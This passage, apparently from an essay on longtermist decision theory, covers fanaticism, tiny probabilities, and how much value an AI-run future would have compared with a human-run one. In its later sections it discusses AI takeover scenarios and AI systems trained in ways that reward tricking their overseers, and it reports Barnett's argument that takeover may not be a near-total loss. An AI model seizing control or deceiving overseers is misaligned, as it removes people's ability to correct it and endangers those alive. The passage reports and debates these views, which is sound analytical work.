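If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this trade a finite number of times leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain benefit at the start, so the theory is reckless.

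Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But they would then pay a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first. They would be back where they started, minus the fee, and willing to begin trading again. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this kind of foreseeable loss as evidence that such preferences are irrational.

### The case for accepting the gamble

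Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone thinks a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving a billion for certain. Would the same chance of saving enough lives be better than saving one life for certain?

If so, multiplying every payoff by a billion reverses the person's preference, even though the two choices have the same structure. The certain life becomes a billion lives for certain, while the gamble is still a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of something huge. If not, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Someone who thinks the importance of extra lives levels off can accept the reversal, but the sudden jump between nearly equal probabilities is hard to defend.

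Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose someone refuses the one-in-10¹⁵ gamble but doesn't know how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If their uncertainty is wide enough, then for any total value, past and future combined, the gamble can give them a better chance of reaching it.

For example, suppose their estimate of the past follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, and half the probability lies within 10²⁴ lives of the middle value. Saving a billion lives for certain adds about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the chance that the total exceeds the middle value. A gamble with a large enough prize adds 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The gamble also gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any other total, so it seems better overall.

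Yet if the person studied the Indus Valley and learned exactly what happened, they would go back to refusing the gamble, whatever they found. They can therefore predict that more knowledge would reverse their judgement. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and a lottery creates 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the expected total is infinite. A fanatic can choose between two separate tickets for this lottery, one of which always creates an extra life. The ticket with the bonus is clearly better. But its result must be finite, so whatever it is, a fanatic who learns it would rather have the other ticket before its draw. The fanatic knows this in advance.

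Weaker versions of Wilkinson's principles, combined with other assumptions, still support fanaticism, so Russell doesn't conclude that it is false. But the Indus Valley argument doesn't show that fanatics are more consistent than anyone else.

Fanatics must also care about infinite payoffs above everything else. If a finite prize can justify a gamble at any odds, an infinite prize can too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and they are right. As long as these descendants had any doubt, they would probably spend almost everything on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

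The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that expected values are a good guide only over many repetitions, and each of us lives once. Wilkinson replies that many people's choices together determine how well the world goes, so unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. This reply works for moderately small chances. But if all 8 billion people alive today each took a separate one-in-10¹⁵ gamble, the chance that anyone won would be only 1 in 125,000.

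### A ceiling on utility

Expected utility theory offers a way to refuse these gambles. It averages utility, a score for weighing risks, which can level off as the number of lives grows even if each extra life adds the same value. Suppose *n* lives have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 10¹²). Saving a billion lives for certain then has an expected utility of about 0.001, while a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility below 10⁻¹⁵.

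Near the ceiling, however, tiny harms can outweigh enormous gains. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads gives someone 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years wouldn't justify adding one second to the misery.

A ceiling on utility, like a ceiling on value, can make the importance of helping people depend on distant events. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could become trivial because life went well far away.

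That objection is weaker than it looks, because Russell shows that people who count only the number of lives can't always ignore distant events, even without a ceiling. Let W be the coin-toss lottery, and suppose a separate coin toss determines the results of two more lotteries, X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's result. On tails, X and Y swap. X then has a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3 and so on, always one fewer than W at the same odds. The same is true of Y, so W is better than either. Yet X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W. If X took place here and Y in a distant galaxy, the pair would be as good as two copies of W, although X and Y are each worse than W.

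Even with a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, tiny chances of vast suffering would still dominate decisions unless there were also a floor on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find such a floor even less plausible than a ceiling.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, and Monton defends a version of this. The proposal gives a simple reason to refuse the stranger in Pascal's Mugging, who promises to use magic to give you an astronomically long life in return for your wallet.

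The philosopher Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that, by the same reasoning, people who may ignore anything below one in a trillion may also ignore probabilities slightly above that, and repeating the argument would eventually let them ignore everything. Smith's preferred version avoids this problem by letting the threshold vary between decisions, but it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

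A threshold also makes the answer depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Ten more years of life might have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes when their combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. But under that rule, 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the threshold are no better than one life at a probability just above it. Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that any precise rule of this kind leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

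There are also small risks that nobody should ignore. Suppose each car journey carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a death that a seatbelt would prevent. A driver who ignored probabilities below one in a million would never have a reason to wear a seatbelt, although over 50,000 journeys the risk adds up to 1 in 200. The driver could avoid this mistake by judging all the journeys together. But people who work to prevent extinction could also judge their efforts together, which might raise their chance of success above the threshold. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues more generally that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

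In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen likewise argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still be longtermists. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, 1 in 6, is far above any plausible threshold for ignoring a probability. A single donor's effect on that risk may be far below it, so the result depends on whether the threshold applies to each donor or to everyone's combined efforts.

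### Risk aversion

Someone could instead refuse the gamble because they dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For example, a chance *p* of winning might count as only *p*². The one-in-10¹⁵ chance then has a weight of 10⁻³⁰, so 10³⁰ lives at those odds count the same as one certain life.

That is enough to reject the original gamble, but a prize of 10⁴⁰ lives would count for 10 billion and again outweigh the certain billion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory avoids recklessness only if utility also has a ceiling. Risk aversion makes the problem worse for small chances of disaster, because the same formula gives a small chance *q* of the worst outcome a weight of 1 − (1 − *q*)², or about 2*q*. A tiny risk of vast suffering therefore counts for about twice as much as before.

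Averaging across theories doesn't help either, because the average has no upper limit if any one theory's utility has none. Someone unsure which theory is right could instead follow the one they find most likely, but they would then ignore every other theory.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The examples so far have used exact odds, but nobody can measure a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of a vast future. If the true chance could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹², the gamble is worth between 10⁵ and 10¹⁸ expected lives, so it could be far worse or far better than the certain billion.

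Often we don't know whether an action helps. Publishing research on a dangerous virus could help people develop vaccines or help someone make a weapon. Suppose a project could move humanity's chance of survival up or down by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the size of change Tarsney gives for $1 million. If the project has a 60% chance of helping, it raises the chance of survival by 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on average. If it has only a 45% chance of helping, it lowers the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ on average. Philosophers call the inability to judge an action's overall long-run effects cluelessness. It also affects ordinary choices such as saving a child's life, because that child's descendants could change the distant future for better or worse.

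One response is to avoid options with unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that this kind of preference can lead people to lose something they could have kept for free, and get nothing in return.

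Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another, and that this sometimes justifies rounding them to zero. Someone who takes this approach could still give full weight to a ticket in a fair lottery with 10¹⁵ entries, because its odds are known. But lacking evidence for an exact probability doesn't show that it is zero, and with 10³⁰ lives at stake, even a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10 billion expected lives.

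A better reason for doubt is that some claims should become less believable as the prize grows. A stranger who promises you a million years of life could promise a trillion without offering any more evidence. If the chance that the promise is true falls as fast as the prize rises, a larger promise has no more expected value than a smaller one. This argument is weaker for the solar future, whose size is estimated from measurements of the Sun.

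The expected value of the future may not exist. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports something like a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that its average is undefined. We could then never use expected value theory alone to conclude that one real option is better than another.

### Why discounting is a poor way out

Discounting can avoid fanaticism by making a vast but distant payoff almost worthless. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* calls discounting future lives ethically contentious and favors ignoring small probabilities instead.

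Discounting also targets the wrong feature of the gamble:

| Prospect | Chance | Expected lives | Weighted value at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ lives in 6,900 years | Certain | 10³⁰ | About 1 |
| 10³⁰ lives next year | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |

The certain prospect loses nearly all its value because it is distant, while the improbable one loses only 1%. A δ of 1% therefore does not protect us from a stranger who promises a miracle tomorrow. The probabilities should already include the extinction hazard and other doubts about whether a vast future will happen.

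### Preventing extinction for people alive today

Governments can have good reason to reduce extinction risk without relying on tiny probabilities or the far future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* starts with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. These imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe killed at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

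Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect it to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if discounted at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the discounted benefit to them alone is worth $517 billion.

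The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. If the package cut the risk by only 0.07 points, the benefits to Americans alive today would no longer cover its cost. But Shulman and Thornley deliberately made several cautious assumptions, and they think 0.5 points is more likely.

They also think the usual longtermist argument demands too much of governments. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits spending, and they argue that policies based on it would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policies would.

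The argument is weaker for private donors, who can choose between causes. If the package cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $80,000 spent. Even with a cut of 0.5 points, each life would cost about $16,000. Wilkinson cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets prevent a child's death for about $3,710. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore choose the nets, unless some part of the package is much cheaper than the average.

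## Is a future run by AI worth less than one run by humans?

An AI takeover might destroy only part of the future's value, because AI systems that took control could go on to build a civilisation, perhaps across the whole galaxy, whether or not they spared any humans. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, so we can't treat Ord's 10% estimate for existential risk from AI like a 10% chance of such a strike.

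Let *f* be the expected value of the AI-run future divided by the expected value of the human-run one. Removing a takeover risk of *p* then saves this share of the human-run future:

$$p \times (1-f)$$

With a risk of 10%, the results are:

| *f* | The AI-run future is | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | As bad as the human-run one is good | 20% |
| 0 | No better than extinction | 10% |
| 0.2 | A fifth as good | 8% |
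| 0.9 | Nearly as good | 1% |
| 1 | Equally good | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Half as good again | −5% |

If *f* is 0.9, removing a 10% risk of takeover is worth only as much as removing a 1% risk from an asteroid. (One percent of the solar future is still 5 × 10²² lives.)

### Does the case for human control rest on valuing the species?

In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) questioned why anyone should draw the moral boundary around the human species. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and x-risk stands for existential risk.) Barnett developed this into a full argument in essays from 2024 and 2025.

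The essays start from the usual case for delaying advanced AI, which borrows Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed. Barnett accepts that argument for asteroid risks, but a large civilisation may continue after an AI takeover, and an impartial utilitarian counts welfare or satisfied preferences equally whoever has them. Barnett concludes that such a utilitarian has no default reason to prefer the human-run future, and that people who treat takeover as a near-total loss usually value the human species for its own sake.

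Barnett claims that *f* is very uncertain, that it could be above or below 1, and that people who assume it is close to 0 rarely offer evidence. Barnett doesn't claim to have shown that *f* is 1.

Human control could produce more welfare if it made future minds more likely to be conscious, or if humans were more eager than AI systems to create good lives. Barnett doubts both. Aligned and unaligned systems would probably learn from similar data, so it is hard to see why only the aligned ones would be conscious. Few humans try to maximise total welfare. Birth rates are falling, most people would rather preserve nature than fill it with happy minds, and humans breed most farm animals for food.

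Strange goals don't necessarily make a life worthless either. Wanting a luxury watch is not obviously nobler than wanting to make a paperclip, and an AI system might feel satisfaction when it gets what it wants.

Barnett also offers a thought experiment about the human species. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the aliens. They probably would, but that choice also gives living people a century of happiness instead of two years of misery, so even someone who cares a great deal about humanity's survival could make it.

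### Do AI systems have welfare?

If AI systems felt nothing and created nobody who did, *f* would be 0 on any view that values only welfare. In 2026, opinion was sharply divided on whether AI systems feel anything, even among the companies that build them.

Anthropic says in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally. In October it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Elgan (2026), in *Is AI conscious?*, quotes the company as saying that the rule applies only in extreme cases, and traces the rule to Anthropic's research on whether models have wellbeing worth protecting. The policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). A company could take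 such a small precaution even if it thought AI welfare quite unlikely.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Among other arguments, he says that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are no evidence of an inner life, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls that status uncertain. That seems right, but for the same reason, if a model were trained to deny having feelings, its denials would be no evidence that it lacked them.

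Suleyman also argues that consciousness probably evolved to keep living things alive, and that language models have no body to keep stable. Barnett replies to this kind of argument that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information. But octopuses are alive too, so they fit the biological theory equally well. Suleyman accepts that the science isn't settled, which makes it hard to justify flatly denying that AI is conscious. That denial also concerns today's models, and AI systems that ran a civilisation for a million years could be very different.

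Doubt about digital welfare in general lowers *f* less than one might expect, because it also lowers the value of the human-run future. Newberry's totals for the Solar System are 10²⁷ biological lives or 10³⁰ digital ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds can have welfare. If they can, both civilisations create 10³⁰ equally good digital lives. If they can't, humans create 10²⁷ biological lives and the AI-run future is worth nothing. Then:

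$$f = \frac{0.5 \times 10^{30}}{0.5 \times 10^{30} + 0.5 \times 10^{27}} \approx 0.999$$

If humans would instead create only biological people whatever the truth about digital minds, *f* would be 500. A more serious worry is that some digital designs have welfare and others don't. Humans who cared about this could choose designs that have welfare, while AI systems that didn't care might choose whichever was cheapest.

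How humans treat AI systems also affects the value of a human-run future. If humans kept vast numbers of AI workers in misery, and that suffering cancelled half the value of their civilisation, an *f* of 0.2 would become 0.4. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned ones. Suleyman fears that systems trained to think they may have rights will be harder to control. If so, that would raise the probability of a takeover, *p*, but we would still have to estimate *f* separately.

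### Would AI systems use resources well?

Even conscious AI systems could spend most of the universe's resources on things with little value. Barnett's critics argue that a civilisation creates far more value when someone deliberately tries to create it than when value is a by-product of work or trade.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the best use of resources is 1,000 times as valuable as an ordinary one. A human-run civilisation that devoted 1% of its resources to the best use, and the rest to ordinary uses, would get 91% of its value from that 1%. An AI-run civilisation with only ordinary uses would have an *f* of 0.09, even though the two would differ in how they used only 1% of their resources.

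Barnett answers that selfish AI systems can create value too, because a system that gave itself an intensely happy experience would add as much welfare as one that gave the same experience to somebody else. The critics reply that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, and that training may produce systems that want to change the world rather than feel anything in particular. Both sides are guessing about minds that don't exist yet. Still, if the best uses of resources are rare and specific, knowing nothing about what AI systems want is a reason to expect them to miss those uses. Barnett can fairly reply that most humans aren't aiming at those uses either.

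An AI-run future could also be worse than extinction. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, so AI systems might build workers that feel pain if this made them more useful. AI systems might also have none of the empathy that partly restrains humans. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI-run future is worth 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is worth −3. The average is −0.03, so the small chance of a terrible outcome outweighs the good. Redwood Research expects a takeover to make the future "much less good" even if people survive it, partly because of what AI systems might do with distant resources.

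### By whose values?

Some critics think Barnett asks for a neutral standard that doesn't exist. They judge futures by human values, or by their own, and expect AI systems to care about other things.

One critic illustrates this with a toy model in which there are a million possible value systems and humans hold 1,000 of them in equal shares, including yours. Under human control, your values get a thousandth of the influence. AI systems with values picked at random would give them a millionth on average, so by your standards *f* is 0.001.

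Barnett objects that AI values wouldn't be random, because the systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If there were a 20% chance that they had inherited humanity's mix of values and an 80% chance that their values were random, *f* would be about 0.2. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how well human values carry over in training, which we can't learn from the model.

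Barnett also points out that human values change. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so its supporters can't assume that later generations will share it. Critics respond that parents and children share genes and a culture, so their values are much closer than those of humans and AI systems. This is convincing over one or two generations but much less so over the million years of the solar future, since nobody knows how far human values would drift.

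A better reply appeals to the values people would hold after long and careful reflection. A human-run civilisation could take its time and still hand over control if it decided that AI systems would do better. After a takeover, humans couldn't take control back. Barnett replies that the option to wait is worth having only if human judgement is good. That is true, but it only needs to be good enough to recognise some of the cases in which handing over would be a mistake.

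### The people alive at the time

A takeover could be a terrible wrong even if *f* were 1. If it killed half of all living people, as Redwood Research guesses, a 10% risk of takeover would mean about 400 million expected deaths. On the total view, these deaths barely affect *f*, because 4 billion lives are a tiny fraction of the solar future. But someone who believes that killing or subjugating people is wrong regardless of the consequences can condemn a takeover without estimating *f*. One of Barnett's critics adds that we inherited obligations to the next few generations and have no right to give away their influence.

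Barnett agrees that the death of everyone alive would be a disaster, and so sees AI takeover as a danger to billions of people, to weigh against other things that kill them and against what AI could do for them. But Barnett doesn't think this gives preventing takeover the overwhelming priority that Bostrom's argument gives to preventing an asteroid strike.

### Which AI systems would be good successors?

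In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what humans want, would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a "good successor" if giving it control is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI leads to the human-run future, a good successor has an *f* above 0.9.

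Christiano separates the question of whether a future run by AI would be valuable from the question of whether an AI deserves sympathy. A system could be capable of suffering, and so deserve kind treatment, and still do nothing worthwhile with a galaxy's resources. He thinks comparing AI systems to companies is just as accurate as comparing them to humanity's children, as many people do when they expect to be proud of them. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also worries that developers will be able to build systems that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

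He still thinks some unaligned AI systems would be good successors, and defends this with an example he admits is bizarre. Suppose we simulated a planet until it evolved a civilisation much like ours, and then gave that civilisation control of our world. If every civilisation in our position did the same, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from taking advantage, we would hand over control only to a civilisation that would have made the same offer to others.

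The example suggests that a good successor needn't share our particular goals. We can infer little from it about systems that companies train on text and rewards, because those systems have a history nothing like ours. Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI, because it leaves people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

A few people have put numbers on *f*:

| Who | Guess at *f* | Saved by removing a 10% takeover risk |
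|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 0.25, but further thought could move it to 0 or above 0.9 | 7.5% |
| Greenblatt | 0.1 to 0.3 | 7% to 9% |
| Barnett, if AI arrives at once | 0.15 | 8.5% |
| Barnett, if AI arrives in 100 years | 0.5 | 5% |

In the discussion under Barnett's 2023 post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he expects aliens would achieve between 50% and 90% of the value of human control, more than AI systems that took over. Aliens would have evolved much as humans did, so he thinks we should be fairly willing to trade places with them. He views AI systems that took over differently, because a successful takeover is evidence that their developers failed to give them good values. As a somewhat worse than typical case, he imagines a system that developers train on the equivalent of 100 million years of low-quality web text, then reward for results in ways that favour tricking its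 overseers.

Barnett finds it odd to trust aliens more than AI systems that learn from human data and that humans try hard to align. Evolution rewards deception too, and people often lie about what they would do with power.

Barnett's guesses in the same discussion are close to Greenblatt's, at least for AI that arrives soon. Barnett scored four outcomes, setting aligned AI tomorrow at 100%. Unaligned AI tomorrow scores 15%. If AI arrives in 100 years, the aligned version scores 50% and the unaligned one 25%. The 0.5 in the table comes from these last two scores. The figures reflect Barnett's attachment to people and communities that exist now, most of which will be gone in a century, rather than the impartial utilitarianism of the later essays.

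These figures are rough estimates. Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question, and Barnett hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. The figures are useful mainly because they show that even people who worry about AI takeover don't all treat it as equivalent to extinction.

The comparison also depends on which humans would be in charge. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers a person or small group that uses AI to seize power. It argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human, because evolution often rewarded cruelty and selfishness, while developers can try not to. If so, *f* could be above 1 when the alternative is a dictator. But developers might reward the wrong behaviour by accident. The paper also concedes, as Greenblatt does, that AI systems look much worse once we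 suppose that they have actually seized power.

Humans could also choose to hand over control. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such systems could have a much higher *f* than ones that took power by force, because people would have had the chance to reject bad candidates.

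### How *f* changes from one moral view to another

So far *f* has mostly measured total welfare without discounting. To see how much this matters, suppose the human-run future combines the Earth-bound future with the solar one, which starts in year 1,000. After a takeover, AI systems build a solar civilisation on the same date that is worth a fifth as much, and nobody but the surviving humans has any welfare before then. The table compares a takeover that permanently halves the Earth's population with one that kills everyone:

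| View | *f* if half survive | *f* if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, δ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total view, δ = 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total view, δ = 3.5% | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| Person-affecting, counting only people alive now | 0.5 | 0 |

At a δ of 0 or 1%, the solar civilisation counts for so much that the fate of the Earth's population hardly matters. At 3.5%, the solar civilisation counts for almost nothing, and *f* depends on how many humans survive.

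The person-affecting view gives the same kind of answer for a different reason. It gives no weight to the AI civilisation, however good it becomes, because its future members don't exist yet. AI systems already running at the takeover would be an exception if they have welfare. A view that also counts future misery, but not future happiness, could make *f* very large if the AI civilisation contained more suffering than the human one, because it would count both futures as bad and the AI-run one as worse.

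On a bounded view, *f* can be close to 1 even if AI systems waste nearly everything. The earlier formula sets value at R/(R + 1), where R is the number of well-used star systems. A human-run future that used all 10²² stars well would then be worth almost exactly 1, and so would an AI-run future that used only a fifth of them well. If AI systems left humans one star system to run well, and did nothing good or bad with the rest, *f* would be 0.5. With nine star systems, *f* would be 0.9 under this formula but less than a billionth of a trillionth on a linear view.

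A bounded view therefore values a certain partial success very differently from a small chance of complete success. If AI systems are certain to achieve a fifth of the possible value, *f* is 0.2 on a linear view and about 1 on this bounded one. If they have a 20% chance of achieving all of it and an 80% chance of achieving nothing, *f* is 0.2 on both. People who guess that *f* is 0.2 seldom say which they mean. On separate counting, a single star system of misery would also be enough to halve *f*.

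Discounting also makes *f* sensitive to when expansion begins. At a δ of 1%, an AI civilisation worth a fifth as much as the human one would equal it in value if it began spreading 161 years sooner. Without discounting, the same head start would add only about 0.02% to the value of a civilisation that lasts a million years.

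## How much value does human control secure?

The ratio *f* compares the value of an AI-run future with that of a human-run one, but it doesn't show how good the human-run one would be. Suppose humans in control would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, and AI systems would achieve a fifth as much as humans. Preventing an otherwise certain takeover would then raise the future's value from 2% of the best feasible level to 10%, but the other 90% would still be missing even with humans in control.

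### Three reasons to want control

If an AI system ran the world exactly as people would choose after long reflection and never made a mistake, anyone who still objected to its rule would have to value self-government for its own sake. Everyone else values human control for its results, either because they think humans would use resources better than AI systems or because they think humans in control could correct mistakes.

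Humans might use resources better than AI systems that seized power, because people already care about happiness, friendship and knowledge, and nobody knows what those systems would care about. But this supports human control only as long as humans are the better managers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

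The ability to correct mistakes is most valuable when people know little about which future to aim for. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible future would look like. He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Suppose humanity is heading for a future worth 10% of the best, and control gives it a 5% chance of finding and switching to one worth 90%. The expected value rises from 10% to 14%. But control also allows people to switch to a worse future. If there were also a 5% chance of switching to one worth −90%, the expected value would fall to 9%.

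*Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that viatopia sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. It argues instead for adapting existing markets and democracies, which already correct errors and let people with different values live together.

Self-government is valuable in itself if the people of a well-run colony still have grounds to complain that they don't decide how they live. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts the political disempowerment of most people among the harms of AI-enabled dictatorship. But most future people may not be human. If digital and biological minds shared the Solar System's resources equally, Newberry's totals would imply about 1,000 digital lives for every biological one. If those digital minds had welfare and opinions, human control would mean that about 0.1% of the population ruled the rest.

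### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill's model from August 2025 estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{value} = S \times F$$

*S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. *F* is how good the future would then be on average, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill suggests 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which makes the future worth 8% of the best. Removing all the risk, which would raise *S* to 100%, would add 2 percentage points. Raising *F* to just 12.5% would add the same amount, and raising it to 100% would add 72 points.

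The result depends heavily on the inputs, most of which come from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025):

| *S* | *F* | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 80% | 95% | 19 points | 4 points | 0.2 |

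Human control mostly affects *S*, because MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe along with extinction. If an AI-run future would be worth almost nothing, control is necessary, since the product is close to zero without it. But control is far from sufficient if *F* is only 10%. The last row fits someone who thinks that value has an upper bound and that humans would easily reach it, in which case keeping control secures nearly all the possible value. If *f* is close to 1, control may not even be necessary.

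Forethought defines a catastrophe more precisely as anything that makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI-run future worth 2% as much as the best one would therefore count as survival. People who expect AI systems to create some value should count takeover under *F* rather than *S*, where it lowers the average.

Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the model suggests, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. Anyone who averts a catastrophe is then 95% likely to be in the badly run world. On average, the future they save is worth 1.9% of the best future, compared with the 10% average across the two cases.

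The model shows how much value is missing, but nobody knows how to recover most of it. One country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for distant galaxies or rights for digital minds would need wide agreement. Forethought thinks that if the case for working on flourishing fails, this difficulty is probably why.

### Why people in control could miss most of the value

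In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would aim for the best future if they had the power to reach it.

People might have the wrong values. Liberal values have spread over the last two centuries, but we judge that change by the values it gave us. Much past progress also came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital servants that never complain.

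People might also disagree more about what they want as technology improves. Nearly everyone today wants health, wealth and freedom, partly because these help with almost any goal. But with better technology, someone who values only pleasure might create minds in a state of uniform bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences might consider nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. Whichever directions they take, they are still close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles.

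People might also not care much about the good. Even the very rich may not run out of selfish uses for their money. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wishes, such as wanting endless copies of oneself, could use up whole galaxies. Superintelligent advice wouldn't make people care more about the good if they only wanted to know how to get more of what they already liked.

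Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the problem remains whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find them too strange to act on, and if there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. This is a strong argument against expecting nearly everyone to agree, but a good future may need only some people to aim for it. MacAskill once put *F* below 1% and now puts it at 5–10%.

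### Trade and threats

A minority who want the best future could get most of it by trading with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the minority. Each group would then get almost everything it wanted.

Trade is harder between groups that all want as many resources as possible, because none has any to spare, but they can still gain if they share a goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of their own copies at 100 and a galaxy of happy civilisations, whoever owns it, at 1. Acting separately, they would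 all choose copies and get 100 each, but if they all agreed to create happy civilisations, each would get a million. With only 50 owners, the same agreement would give each of them 50, so they would refuse it.

Threats could destroy these gains. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who did care handed over their resources. Those people would either lose resources they would have used well or risk the torture being carried out.

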